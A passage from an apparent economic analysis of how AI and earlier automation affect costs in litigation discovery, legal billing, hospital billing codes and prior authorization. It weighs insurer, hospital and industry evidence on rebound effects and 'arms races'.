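2. The software compares the words and concepts in the marked documents with those in all the others. It gives each document a score, which estimates the probability that the document is responsive.
3. The lawyers check a fresh sample of the software's decisions, and the software adjusts its scoring to fit their corrections.
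4. They repeat the third step until the scores settle down and the software and the lawyers seldom disagree.
5. The lawyers choose a cut-off score. They read the documents above it, partly to catch privileged ones, and leave the rest unread.

Much of the saving depends on the cut-off. A low one misses fewer responsive documents but leaves more to read.

A lawyer who reads 50 documents an hour would need 20,000 hours to review a million. Pace and Zakaras cite a study suggesting that predictive coding would have saved about 80 percent of the review hours on a set of documents that lawyers had already reviewed in the ordinary way. That saving would cut the 20,000 hours to 4,000. The study came from Equivio, which sold predictive coding software, and it did not count the vendor's fees. If review spending also fell by 80 percent, the total cost of producing documents would fall by 58 percent.

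The few accuracy studies available in 2012 suggested that the software found at least as many relevant documents as human readers. Yet none of the eight companies was using it for review. Law firms stood to lose income from it, and lawyers were afraid of being the first to defend it before a judge. Judges began to approve its use that year.

### What happened to total spending

The saving in this example would disappear only if the company reviewed five times as many documents. Growth on this scale seems quite possible, given the figures on total spending.

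The longest series of estimates comes from ComplexDiscovery, a research publication that covers the industry. According to its *Market Intelligence*, worldwide spending on e-discovery software and services fell only once between 2012 and 2025, during the pandemic in 2020.

| | 2012 | 2025 | 2030 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $4.7 billion | $19.6 billion | $28.1 billion |
| Share spent on review | 73% | 62% | 52% |
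| Review | $3.5 billion | $12.2 billion | $14.6 billion |
| Collection and processing | $1.3 billion | $7.5 billion | $13.5 billion |

Total spending roughly quadrupled between 2012 and 2025, or tripled after adjusting for US inflation. Review spending rose to about three and a half times its 2012 level. If the cost of reviewing a document had fallen by 80 percent, the 2025 review budget would have paid for about 18 times as many documents as the 2012 budget.

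These numbers are rough. ComplexDiscovery (2026) describes its model as proprietary and based on other organisations' published estimates and vendor disclosures. Many of those sources sell e-discovery products, invest in them or sell research about them. The 2012 split between tasks applies RAND's result from 57 cases to the whole world. The increase is too large to result only from errors in these sources and assumptions, but the model cannot establish its exact size.

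The price per document is even harder to determine. Because data is growing faster than spending, ComplexDiscovery infers that unit costs are falling. It expects the world's data to grow from 181 zettabytes in 2025 to 812 in 2030 (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes), while spending grows by only 43 percent. Spending per zettabyte would then fall from about $108 million to $35 million. But most of the world's data, such as films and sensor readings, will never be used in a lawsuit, so this ratio would fall even if the cost of reviewing an email stayed the same.

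ComplexDiscovery expects spending on document review to grow by less than 4 percent a year to 2030, not much faster than inflation, and credits AI with holding it down. Generative AI can judge each document against a lawyer's plain-language instructions, without first learning from thousands of marked examples. ComplexDiscovery expects spending on collection and processing to grow by about 80 percent over the same period. As review gets cheaper, a larger share of the money goes to finding and extracting files from a growing number of places.

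### Large companies' litigation costs

Litigation spending also rose before predictive coding. *Litigation Cost Survey of Major Companies* (2010), which Lawyers for Civil Justice sponsored with two other business groups, reports that the average respondent's outside litigation costs rose 73 percent, from $66 million in 2000 to nearly $115 million in 2008. American consumer prices rose by about 25 percent over the same period. Among the 20 companies that supplied figures for every year, the average more than doubled, to $140 million. Hourly rates changed relatively little, so the increase seems to have come mainly from more work.

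The survey's sponsors were campaigning for tighter limits on discovery, and fewer than 20 percent of the Fortune 200 companies they approached answered any of the questions. The $66 million and $115 million averages cover outside litigation costs in general. Curl and colleagues describe them as costs in cases with more than $250,000 in legal fees, but that threshold applied only to the survey's questions about individual major cases.

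In major cases that went to trial in 2008, companies reported producing an average of 4,980,441 pages in discovery, and the parties marked 4,772 pages as exhibits. That is about a thousand pages produced for each exhibit page, though the ratio exaggerates the waste because a page can help settle an argument without becoming an exhibit.

Most lawsuits are not like this. The survey's sponsors acknowledge that the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, got different answers when it surveyed lawyers in a broad sample of recently closed cases. Most of those lawyers found discovery reasonable, and its results suggested that electronic discovery had not led to disproportionate costs. The sponsors reply that the sample included many small practices and civil rights cases. Both surveys can be right if the heavy costs are concentrated in a few very large disputes.

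Chang cites the economist James Bessen's finding that employment of paralegals, the assistants who help lawyers prepare cases, grew as electronic discovery spread, even though they were often the legal staff people expected software to replace. This is weak evidence about document review, because paralegals do many other tasks and lawyers did much of the reviewing. In 45 of the 49 RAND cases with relevant data, outside law firms were the largest expense in review. The number of temporary lawyers hired to read documents would be better evidence.

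### Cheaper legal work and the results clients want

Curl and colleagues treat the history of discovery as a warning about generative AI. They distinguish a lawyer's outputs, such as briefs, motions and contracts, from the outcomes clients want, such as a settled dispute or a completed deal. AI makes the outputs cheaper, but both sides in a lawsuit can produce more of them without either getting a better outcome, as in the contest model.

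They see something similar in contracts, where lawyers try to outwit each other over what to disclose and how to word it. Between 1996 and 2016, American merger agreements grew from 35 to 88 single-spaced pages. The legal scholar John Coates considers the additional pages a useful response to new legal risks. Other scholars think German contracts serve their purpose about as well with fewer words. Unlike a lawsuit, a negotiation can leave both sides better off, so some of the added work may well be worth the cost.

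The argument does not apply to all legal work. A will has no opposing side, and Curl and colleagues accept that AI can simply make estate planning cheaper. The same goes for much of the office work at small law firms. Curl and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Clio, which sells software to law firms, in which lawyers did 2.3 hours of billable work in an average eight-hour day and collected payment for 1.6. If AI took over some of the work of finding clients and collecting payments, opponents would have no reason to respond by doing more of it.

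Extra work can also improve the result. Chang argues that lawyers and clients come to expect the thoroughness that new technology allows, so part of the saving goes toward better quality. This has probably happened to some extent in discovery, given how inconsistent human reviewers were. But a more reliable search and a needlessly wide one both appear in the figures as more documents reviewed.

Curl and colleagues acknowledge that there are few studies of discovery and that it is difficult to say what digitization caused. Their main figures are the company survey and an estimate that discovery makes up a third to a half of litigation costs in cases that use it. Neither shows what would have happened if offices had stayed on paper.

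### Whether the data would have grown anyway

The obvious alternative explanation is that companies had more documents to search. Employees began to send email instead of telephoning, and storage became so cheap that people deleted little. Neither change had much to do with lawsuits. If this explains the whole increase in spending, discovery would have become more expensive even between cooperative opponents, and cheaper review only kept spending from rising faster.

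Large companies' litigation costs rose between 2000 and 2008, before predictive coding was in use, so predictive coding cannot have caused that increase. Keyword search had already made some of the review work cheaper, but the growing volume of email seems a much better explanation for the rise in costs.

The growth of data is a weaker explanation for the years since, because nobody has to search everything a company stores. Lawyers negotiate over whose accounts to search and which years to include, and a judge decides if they cannot agree. Pace and Zakaras thought that some collections had already become too large for people to read thoroughly while a case was in progress. Without better software, judges would presumably have had to narrow the requests. More data made wide searches possible, but they were practical only because review became cheaper.

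Companies also keep so much partly because of lawsuits. A company that expects to be sued must preserve anything that may be relevant, and courts can punish it for deleting relevant files. The managers whom Pace and Zakaras interviewed found the rules so unclear that they had strong incentives to keep too much. Some believed their companies now spent more on preserving documents than on producing them, though most of the companies had never measured the cost of preservation.

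Data has grown everywhere, but ComplexDiscovery places about two thirds of e-discovery spending in the United States, where parties can demand unusually broad discovery. Lawyers for Civil Justice reports that, relative to revenue, multinational companies spent four to nine times as much on litigation in the United States as elsewhere. This shows that procedure strongly affects the level of spending, though it does not prove that procedure caused the growth.

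Growth in data therefore probably explains most of the increase before about 2010. Since then, cheaper review has probably also contributed by allowing wider searches, but the available figures do not show how much.

### What the proportionality rule limits

American federal courts require discovery requests to be proportional to the needs of the case. A judge weighs the burden and expense of a request against factors such as the amount of money in dispute and the likely benefit. Lawyers for Civil Justice pressed for more emphasis on proportionality in 2010, and amendments in 2015 made it more prominent in the rules.

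The rule's weakness is that it takes expense into account, so cheaper review can justify a larger search. Suppose a judge thinks $200,000 is a reasonable amount to spend on discovery in a $2 million dispute. When it costs $1 to review a document, the judge will allow a search of 200,000 documents. If AI cuts the cost to 20 cents, the same $200,000 covers a million documents, and the company can no longer object that a search of that size is too expensive. Total spending then stays the same, a rebound of 100 percent, and the opponent may have up to five times as much to read. Curl and colleagues warn that judges may respond to lower unit costs by approving broader discovery.

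A judge who examined the benefit closely might stop the review sooner, since the last 800,000 documents are likely to contain much less of value than the first 200,000. A fixed limit on the number of people whose files a party must search would preserve more of the saving, as the page limit does in the contest model, but it would sometimes exclude the document that would have decided the case.

Curl and colleagues survey several reforms without committing to any. Some would have courts manage disputes more actively. A judge can already appoint a neutral expert, whom both sides pay, instead of relying on two hired experts who contradict each other. A judge can also appoint a special master, a neutral outsider who supervises discovery and settles disputes over its scope. Both measures make escalation less rewarding, but the outsiders' fees add to the cost. Private arbitration, possibly with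 AI helping to decide cases, is another option if both parties choose it freely.

Other proposals would change who may sell legal services. Most states allow only lawyers to give legal advice, and it is unclear whether an AI tool breaks that rule. Utah and Arizona have tried looser rules on who may own a legal business. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of authorised businesses grew from 19 to 136 in Arizona but shrank from 39 to 11 in Utah, where the state supreme court tightened the conditions. This kind of competition should help people who need a will or a simple contract. In litigation, it would make each document cheaper for both sides, but by Curl and colleagues' own reasoning, that would not necessarily make the dispute cheaper.

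The remaining proposal is to hire more judges. Curl and colleagues cite the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel, who calculated that moving all the money now spent on civil legal aid to the federal courts would increase their capacity by at most 30 percent. More judges would shorten delays but also add to the total cost.

### Who keeps the saving under hourly billing

When software cuts the hours a legal task takes, the way clients pay determines who benefits first. According to Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026), 90 percent of the money companies spend on legal work still goes through standard hourly arrangements. Ambrogi (2026) reports in *Reports of the Billable Hour's Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated, 8am Data Finds* that small and midsized firms that bill only by the hour outnumber those that charge only flat fees by nearly five to one, and that flat fees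 lost ground over the past year.

Suppose a brief takes ten hours at $600 an hour, so the client pays $6,000. If AI reduces the work to five hours and the rate stays the same, the client pays $3,000 and gets the whole saving. To still earn $6,000, the firm would have to charge $1,200 an hour. Thomson Reuters found that rates rose by 7.3 percent in 2025, which is fast but would bring the bill for the five-hour brief to only about $3,200.

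Law firms' hours and revenue have risen, though both would have fallen sharply if large savings of this kind were common and the amount of work had stayed the same. The average firm in Thomson Reuters' sample of 184 billed 1.9 percent more hours in 2025 than in 2024, and its profit rose by 13 percent. In the first quarter of 2026, hours rose by 2.7 percent and rates by 7.0 percent, according to Thomson Reuters' *Law Firm Financial Index Q1 2026* (2026). Law360's *Firm Revenue Climbs 12.4% In First Half Of 2026* reports that revenue rose by 12.4 percent in the first half of the year. Thomson Reuters had forecast in January that demand would be shrinking by the middle of the year.

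Thomson Reuters attributes the surge in 2025 mainly to tariffs, trade wars and upheaval in federal regulation, so AI does not account for all of it. Without AI, hours might have risen further. Law firms are also spending heavily on AI, and their technology budgets rose 9.7 percent in 2025. But across the industry, clients have not yet seen the drop in hours that would show the savings are reaching them.

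Law firms can also keep a saving from AI without raising their rates. They collect only about 86 percent of the value of work by associates (junior lawyers), because they write off hours that clients will not pay for. If AI removes those hours first, the firm's costs fall and the client's bill stays the same. Most clients do not know whether or how their law firms use generative AI, according to Thomson Reuters, so they would find it hard to ask for a share of the saving.

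Higher rates and profits are mostly transfers from clients to lawyers. The increase in lawyers' total hours matters more for the total cost. *The Legal Industry's AI Paradox* (Today's General Counsel, 2026) summarises a survey by the trade publication Artificial Lawyer in which 42 percent of legal and legal technology professionals said they worked more since adopting AI tools, 50 percent about the same and 7 percent less. Self-reported workload is a crude measure, and the summary does not give the number of respondents, but the answers are consistent with the growth in billed hours.

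Hourly billing worsens the escalation in lawsuits because a firm earns more from every additional motion. Under a flat fee, the same motion would cost the firm money, so its lawyers would have a reason to stop sooner. The client would then have to worry about the firm doing too little.

Clients can get around the problem by using cheaper lawyers or doing the work themselves. Thomson Reuters found that clients paid less per hour on average for legal services in 2025 than in 2024, despite the higher rates, because they moved work to less expensive firms. *Law firms' billing model faces disruption* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reports that companies increasingly use AI to do legal work in-house. The evidence on how far this has gone is mixed. *Clients Are Doing the AI Math* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) compares two October reports from companies that sell legal software. Clio reports that AI is increasing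 billable hours, while Everlaw reports that in-house teams are using it to cut spending on outside firms.

A company that does its own routine contracts this way can keep the whole saving, but in a dispute the other side has AI too. In Legal Futures' *Growth in AI-generated legal correspondence "not about to level off"* (2026), in-house lawyers predict that the growth in AI-written letters will continue, and their departments will have to answer many of them.

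## AI tools that code hospital and clinic bills

Earlier billing software made it cheap to send a claim, but people still had to write the notes and choose the codes. Hospitals and clinics now use generative AI for both jobs. An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note, and a coding tool reads the record and proposes codes for the bill. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin et al., 2026) cites a 2024 federal survey in which nearly a third of American hospitals reported using generative AI. In a smaller survey that autumn, 60 percent of 43 non-profit respondents were testing or using scribes, and 45 percent were testing or using tools that code without a human coder.

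These tools could cut the labour that goes into a bill. But they also find more to bill for, and insurers blame them for billions of dollars in added costs.

### From a blood test to a higher payment

Hospital stays fall into payment categories called diagnosis-related groups. Major bowel surgery has three, numbered 329 to 331 in CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v44.0 Definitions Manual*, the federal rulebook for Medicare. They cover patients with a major complication or additional illness, patients with a lesser one, and patients with neither. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an insurer pays $18,000 for a stay in the lowest group and $25,000 for one in the middle group. A coding tool could then raise the payment by $7,000 by moving a patient from the lowest group to the middle one.

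1. The day after the operation, a blood test shows that the patient's haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, has fallen moderately. The surgeon expected some blood loss and decides that the patient needs no treatment.
2. The surgeon mentions the result at the bedside, and the scribe includes it in the note.
3. The coding tool scans the note, the laboratory results and the list of the patient's known conditions. It proposes an additional diagnosis, acute posthaemorrhagic anaemia, which means anaemia caused by recent bleeding.
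4. The surgeon confirms the diagnosis, and the hospital adds its code to the claim.
5. The additional code moves the stay into the middle group, and the insurer pays $25,000.

The care is the same, but the hospital receives $7,000 more. A human coder could have found the blood test too, but only by checking every result for every patient. Livanta (2022), a company that reviews Medicare claims, counts more than 100 codes for anaemia and warns that small differences between them can change the payment group.

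A second complication of the same severity would not raise the payment, so the tool adds the most revenue when a patient's claim would otherwise list no complications. Billing a clinic visit one level higher adds much less money than adding a complication to a hospital claim, but there are far more clinic visits than hospital stays.

### The March study

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers that cover about one in three Americans, published two analyses of these tools in 2026. The first used data from Blue Health Intelligence, an analytics company that the association partly owns, according to BenefitsPRO (2026).

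Wennberg and colleagues examined hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025 for plans with about 62 million members. They looked only at types of stay with more than one severity group, and called a stay complex if its claim was in one of the higher groups. They then looked closely at childbirth, where they could compare anaemia codes with blood transfusions, a common treatment for serious blood loss.

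| Share of stays | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complex stays, tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| Complex stays, other hospitals | 51.2% | 55.4% |
| Births with an anaemia code, high-growth hospitals | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Births with a transfusion, same hospitals | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Births with an anaemia code, other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Births with a transfusion, same hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% |

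(In the rows on births, high-growth hospitals are those where the share of births with an anaemia code grew by at least 30 percent.)

Wennberg and colleagues stress that the rise in complex stays was concentrated in a tenth of the hospitals. But if all the hospitals were the same size, that tenth would account for only about a quarter of the total rise, and the rest would come from hospitals where complex stays rose more slowly.

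To estimate the cost, they compared what the plans paid in 2024–2025 with what the plans would have paid if the share of complex stays had remained at its 2022–2023 level. By this method, coding explained about a fifth of the 9 percent rise in hospital costs per member between 2023 and 2024. But the method attributes every additional complex stay to coding, even when the patient was sicker.

Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher* estimates that more aggressive coding with AI may account for $663 million in national spending on hospital stays and at least $1.67 billion in national spending on outpatient care. HFMA (2026), a trade body for hospital finance staff, says both figures cover the same three years as the claims data.

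The evidence behind these totals is thin. The anaemia codes, the only ones Wennberg and colleagues compared with treatment, added $22 million, about 3 percent of the $663 million. Their paper spreads this sum over the whole study period, while Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* assigns it to a single year. The outpatient figure is more than 70 percent of the combined total, but the paper analyses only hospital stays and gives no method for estimating outpatient costs.

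### The September study

The second analysis puts the added cost to Blue Cross and Blue Shield companies at $942 million. Press accounts describe the period differently. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) quotes the association's statement, which places the increase between 2023 and 2025. Niasse's *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (2026) describes the sum as the added cost over 2024 and 2025 compared with 2023. The two accounts agree if 2023 is the baseline. The sum covers only hospital stays, and it can't be added to the March study's $663 million because the two periods overlap.

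Secondary diagnoses, meaning conditions other than the main reason for the stay, account for $653 million of the total. Among patients having major bowel surgery, diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose 55 percent between early 2023 and late 2025, and diagnoses of excess acid in the body rose 33 percent. Anaemia diagnoses also increased, but transfusions did not. According to the association, a single laboratory value can be enough to support such a diagnosis, which makes these conditions easy for software to find.

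The association's companies cover more than 100 million people, so $942 million over two years is less than $5 per person per year. That is a small part of a health insurance premium, though the cost could grow as more hospitals adopt the tools.

### Whether AI caused the increase

Insurers produced both studies, and neither has data on whether most of the hospitals used AI. Wennberg and colleagues cite surveys and press releases about AI adoption, but they do not match these to the hospitals in their claims data. Their main evidence that AI played a role is that coding intensity rose while surveys showed AI spreading. The association did look at some hospitals where the hospital or a vendor had announced the use of AI. At one of them, a complexity rating rose by 6.7 percent after the announcement, compared with 0.9 percent at other facilities in the state. This is the right kind of comparison,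 but one hospital is not enough to establish whether AI raises coding intensity.

The timing offers limited evidence that AI caused the rise in complex stays. Wennberg and colleagues treat 2022 and 2023 as the years before significant AI adoption. At the fastest-growing hospitals, the share of complex stays rose by 7.4 percentage points in the six quarters to the end of 2023, or about 1.2 points a quarter, and by 5.6 points in the next five quarters, or about 1.1 points a quarter. Some of these hospitals may have adopted AI early, but the share did not rise faster as the tools spread. Wennberg and colleagues also cite research showing that severity codes in American hospitals rose between 2012 and 2019, when people still did the coding.

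Vendors' claims about their tools are more direct evidence that AI raises payments. Wennberg and colleagues list several. One scribe vendor advertises $13,000 a year in added revenue per clinician, and a vendor of coding software promises hospitals five dollars for every dollar they spend. Another vendor announced that the health system Mercyhealth gained 5.1 percent in revenue. These are marketing claims, probably drawn from the most successful customers. Still, vendors who advertise higher revenue can hardly argue that their products don't affect what insurers pay. They argue instead that the tools correct years of incomplete records, according to *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026).

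### Sicker patients, missed diagnoses or padded bills

Hospitals say complex stays have become more common mainly because patients are sicker. The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) cites an ageing population, more chronic disease and the movement of simpler treatments out of hospitals, which leaves hospitals with the harder cases. It reports that the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick hospital patients are, rose by about 5 percent between 2019 and 2024.

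But hospitals calculate the case-mix index from the same billing codes that are in dispute, so more thorough coding would raise it even if patients' health stayed the same. Ageing also can't explain why anaemia codes tripled in three years at some maternity wards and barely changed at others. The association also mentions changes in the rules for coding visits, which could explain part of the outpatient increase but not the rise in anaemia codes.

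A stronger defence is that the high-growth hospitals used to under-record anaemia, and the March study partly supports this. In 2022, they coded it in 4.0 percent of births, about half the rate elsewhere. If the other hospitals' 2025 rate of 8.2 percent is roughly correct, about half of the later rise was catching up, and only the part above 8.2 percent looks excessive. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, a reply from a trade site for billing specialists, notes that hospitals often record this type of anaemia, especially after caesarean deliveries.

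Transfusions are also an imperfect test, because doctors often treat milder anaemia with iron or wait for the patient to recover. At the hospitals where coding hardly changed, at most about one in seven births with an anaemia code involved a transfusion. At the high-growth hospitals, the share fell from at most one in five to one in ten, so by 2025 it was not far below the share elsewhere. The absence of a transfusion suggests that the anaemia was mild, but does not show that the diagnosis was false.

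The best evidence of padding comes from patients' charts. One Blue Cross plan audited births at a hospital system where anaemia codes had risen from 2.9 percent of maternity stays in 2022 to 23.5 percent in 2024. Fewer than 20 percent of the cases met established clinical criteria for anaemia. The plan worked with its own obstetrician and chose one of the most extreme systems in the country, and Wennberg and colleagues don't report how many charts the plan checked. The audit is therefore weak evidence about the average hospital. But strict auditing can't explain a fivefold overcount, and neither sicker patients nor better records can explain most of the rise at this system.

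Razia Hashmi, the Blue Cross association's vice president of clinical affairs, sees "an element of correct coding" in the figures but considers upcoding more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*). Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University quoted in Bot Mutiny, thinks that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate but that some have no bearing on the patient's care. In the bowel surgery example, the patient is anaemic and the claim is accurate, but the insurer still pays $7,000 for a condition the surgeon did not need to treat.

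### Time saved, money moved

The scribes' main benefit is the time they save doctors. The North Carolina study of billing costs found that the doctor's own time on billing tasks cost $6.36 per primary care visit, and its yearly total implies about 4,900 visits per doctor. If a scribe halved that time, it would save each doctor about $15,000 worth of work a year. This is close to the $13,000 in added revenue that the scribe vendor advertises, but the two affect total cost differently. The saved time reduces resource cost, because the doctor can see another patient or go home earlier. The added revenue is mostly a transfer from insurers, except where it pays for additional visits.

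The $942 million in the September study is likewise almost entirely a transfer. The resource cost is what hospitals spend to obtain the money and what insurers spend to resist paying it. If the coding vendor's five-to-one ratio held for the whole sum, hospitals would have paid about $190 million for the software, part of which would be vendors' profit. But hospitals also save the wages of human coders. AI may therefore have lowered the resource cost of coding while raising what patients and employers pay for insurance.

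Insurers and hospitals both expect to save money. PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill* cites forecasts for 2026 of nearly $1 billion in savings from AI at UnitedHealth Group, the parent of a large insurer, and about $400 million at the hospital company HCA Healthcare, partly from automating its billing work. Neither forecast accounts for the extra work that one company's AI creates for the other side.

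A diagnosis added for billing can also harm the patient, because it can become part of their medical record and another doctor may later rely on it. Neither side counts this harm. Bot Mutiny reports that Vanessa Moldovan, who works for a company that sells billing automation, told CNBC she worries about people trusting AI-generated information too much.

### How insurers respond

In a survey by the consulting firm PwC, nearly 70 percent of health plans ranked providers' AI documentation and coding tools among the top three trends pushing up costs for the following year (Olsen, *Health plans say AI is pushing healthcare costs higher*, 2026). The survey measures what insurers believe rather than the tools' effect on costs. Insurers are responding with their own software. STAT's *Insurers say they’ll deploy more AI to combat ‘aggressive’ coding by hospitals* (2025) quotes the finance chief of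 Centene, a large insurer, who thought hospitals had organised their use of AI for coding better than insurers had.

Insurers' cheapest response is automatic downcoding, in which their software replaces a code with a lower-paying one. The American Hospital Association complains that insurers often do this without reading the medical record, and that they often reverse the change when a hospital appeals. Frequent reversals suggest the software downcodes many accurate claims, but the association gives no reversal rate, and hospitals presumably appeal their strongest cases.

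The effect of downcoding depends on how much money is at stake in each claim. Suppose an insurer lowers a clinic visit by one level, reducing the payment by $40, and an appeal would take $50 of staff time. The clinic will not appeal even if it is certain to win, so the insurer keeps the $40 whether or not the original code was right. If the insurer lowers the bowel surgery claim by $7,000 and an appeal costs the hospital $200, the hospital has reason to appeal even with a 3 percent chance of winning. Clinics therefore lose money to downcoding, while hospitals take on more paperwork to contest it. Downcoding is hardest on small practices that code honestly, and it gives them a reason to bill one level too high to offset the expected cut. If AI cut the cost of an appeal to $5, clinics would begin to appeal as well, and insurers would have to respond to those appeals.

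Audits are fairer because someone compares the claim with the patient's chart, but they cost more. Gale (2026) reports in *AI Coding Dispute Intensifies as Payers Challenge Rising Hospital Charges* that insurers have automated part of this work too. BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee points out that once a hospital deletes an AI scribe's audio, it is difficult to establish what the doctor and patient said. The AI-written note may then be the auditor's only record of the conversation that is supposed to justify the code. Keeping the audio would help auditors, but hospitals would have to store many private conversations.

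The American Hospital Association has asked Congress and the administration to stop insurers from systematically lowering payments in this way. It also accuses insurers of hypocrisy. In Medicare Advantage, Medicare pays private insurers more for members who look sicker on paper. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, reported in 2025 that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans. This shows that insurers respond to the same incentive when higher codes earn them more, though it doesn't show that hospitals code accurately.

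### Repricing the codes

Insurers could also accept the codes and change the prices, which would limit the increase in costs without requiring anyone to check individual claims. Mehmet Oz, who heads the agency that runs Medicare, expects AI to "turbocharge" billing and raise costs in the short term, though he thinks long-term savings will justify the increase (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*).

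Suppose hospitals A and B each perform 100 bowel operations a year. At each, 50 patients are simple cases that cost $18,000 to treat, and 50 are complex cases that cost $25,000. For each patient, the insurer pays the average cost of that patient's group. Hospital A then buys a coding tool, which finds mild anaemia in 10 of its simple patients and moves them into the complex group. Each of them still costs $18,000 to treat, so the average cost of the complex group falls, and the insurer lowers its payment for complex cases to match.

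| | Hospital A receives | Hospital B receives | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has the tool | $2,150,000 | $2,150,000 | $4,300,000 |
| Only A has it, old prices | $2,220,000 | $2,150,000 | $4,370,000 |
| Only A has it, new prices | $2,181,800 | $2,118,200 | $4,300,000 |
| Both have it, new prices | $2,150,000 | $2,150,000 | $4,300,000 |

Repricing protects the insurer completely, but hospital A gains $31,800 at hospital B's expense. Hospital B can recover the money by buying the tool too. If the tool costs less than $31,800 a year, the hospitals face the same prisoner's dilemma as the two sides in the lawsuit, and both have a reason to keep spending on coding. Repricing also hurts hospitals with unusually sick patients, because by the last row the insurer pays only about $23,800 for a complex stay that costs $25,000.

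A more targeted change would reduce the payment for particular codes. If mild anaemia no longer moved a stay into a higher-paying group, the hospital and insurer would have no reason to spend money arguing about it. The insurer would have to choose the codes carefully, since some patients with anaemia are seriously ill. Hospitals would presumably use coding tools to find other diagnoses that still raised the payment.

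Wennberg and colleagues would tie severity more closely to objective clinical signs and to treatment. A published haemoglobin threshold would settle many disputes at low cost, but a tool could still find every patient just past it. A treatment requirement would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. But if a hospital must give a transfusion to collect $7,000, it has a reason to give one to a patient who would have recovered without it.

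## Prior authorization: automated requests meet automated reviews

Hospitals and insurers argue over billing codes after treatment, but they argue over prior authorization before it, so the patient has to wait for the outcome. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, finds that 99 percent of people in Medicare Advantage plans need prior authorization for some services, mostly expensive ones such as hospital stays and chemotherapy.

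### One request from order to appeal

In an example from the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a doctor orders 18 sessions of physical therapy, but the insurer's guideline supports only 12.

1. The clinic finds out whether this insurer requires authorization. Four large insurers require it for more than 5,000 procedure codes between them, but only 3 percent of those codes need it at all four. AI tools can search each insurer's policies for the answer.
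2. The clinic fills in the insurer's form, attaches records and explains why the patient needs the treatment. AI tools now pull the facts from the patient's record and draft the explanation.
3. The insurer's software sorts the requests. It can compare each one with the coverage rules, pass the clear cases for approval and prepare a summary of the others for a human reviewer.
4. The reviewer approves 12 sessions and refuses 6. The law requires many insurers to have a medical professional review every denial.
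5. The doctor can send more evidence, telephone a doctor who works for the insurer, or appeal. AI tools estimate which denials the insurer is likely to reverse and draft the appeal letter.

Patients can also use AI to appeal denials. Slashdot's *AI Arms Race Emerging Between Patients and Health Insurers*, a summary of a PBS television report, describes two free tools, Fight Health Insurance and Counterforce Health. A patient uploads the denial letter, and the tool writes an appeal that cites the relevant regulations and medical arguments.

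Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* that 37 percent of large insurers in a 2024 survey used AI for prior authorization. The paper summarises their January review in *Health Affairs*. They found little concrete evidence on how well the tools work for either side.

### Denials, appeals and reversals

The best figures come from Medicare Advantage, whose insurers must report their decisions to the government. KFF gives these totals for 2024:

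| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million | |
| Denied in full or in part | 4.1 million | 7.7% of requests |
| Appealed | about 470,000 | 11.5% of denials |
| Reversed in full or in part | about 380,000 | 80.7% of appeals |

A reversal rate of 80.7 percent suggests that insurers refuse a lot of care they should cover, though some of the original requests may only have lacked a document. Doctors presumably appeal their strongest cases, so the 3.6 million denials that were not appealed would be overturned less often. But if even 40 percent of those were overturned, patients would get about 1.5 million more approvals a year. Cheap appeals could help many patients, and insurers would have to pay for the additional care as well as for reviewing the appeals.

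The amount of paperwork can also vary widely for a similar number of refusals. UnitedHealth Group received 1.0 requests per member and denied 12.8 percent of them, while Elevance received 3.0 and denied 4.2 percent. Both denied about 13 requests per 100 members, but Elevance and the doctors who deal with it handled three times as many requests per member. Elevance's rules may still hold down spending in a way these figures don't measure, if doctors avoid ordering treatments they would have to justify.

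### What the industry told the Peterson institute

In January 2026 the Peterson Health Technology Institute held a closed workshop for senior people from hospitals, insurers, technology companies, investment firms and federal agencies. Its April report concludes that AI may make prior authorization cheaper for individual organisations but has not reduced costs across the system. Several participants described "bot wars", in which automated exchanges multiply the messages about a single request. One healthcare provider complained that the review queue was growing because "bots don't get tired of asking questions."

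The workshop's rules prevented anyone from identifying the speakers, which probably made them franker but also means that outsiders cannot check their stories. The report does not count the additional messages. Its conclusion about system costs rests on a lack of evidence that AI has lowered the average cost once the price of the tools is included, which is weaker than evidence that costs have stayed the same. KFF's *The AI Arms Race in Administrative Health Care* (2026), an interview with the institute's director, still treats the effect on national spending as an open question.

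The Medicare Advantage figures show no surge in requests through 2024. Insurers received about 1.7 requests per member that year, the same as in 2019, and the total grew because membership rose from 22 million to 33 million. However, these figures count decisions, so they would not show whether a request took two messages or ten. They also end before many of the newest tools came into use.

### How many more cycles would cancel the saving

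The institute, citing *Perceptions of prior authorization burden and solutions* (Sahni, Istvan and colleagues, 2024), puts the cost of one submission cycle at $40 to $50 for the insurer and $20 to $30 for the provider. At the midpoints, a cycle costs $45 plus $25, or $70. If AI cut the insurer's cost to $36 and the provider's to $5, a cycle would cost $41. These reduced costs are assumptions, with a larger cut for the provider because drafting a request seems easier to automate than judging one.

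| | Insurer spends | Provider spends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cycles before AI | $45,000 | $25,000 | $70,000 |
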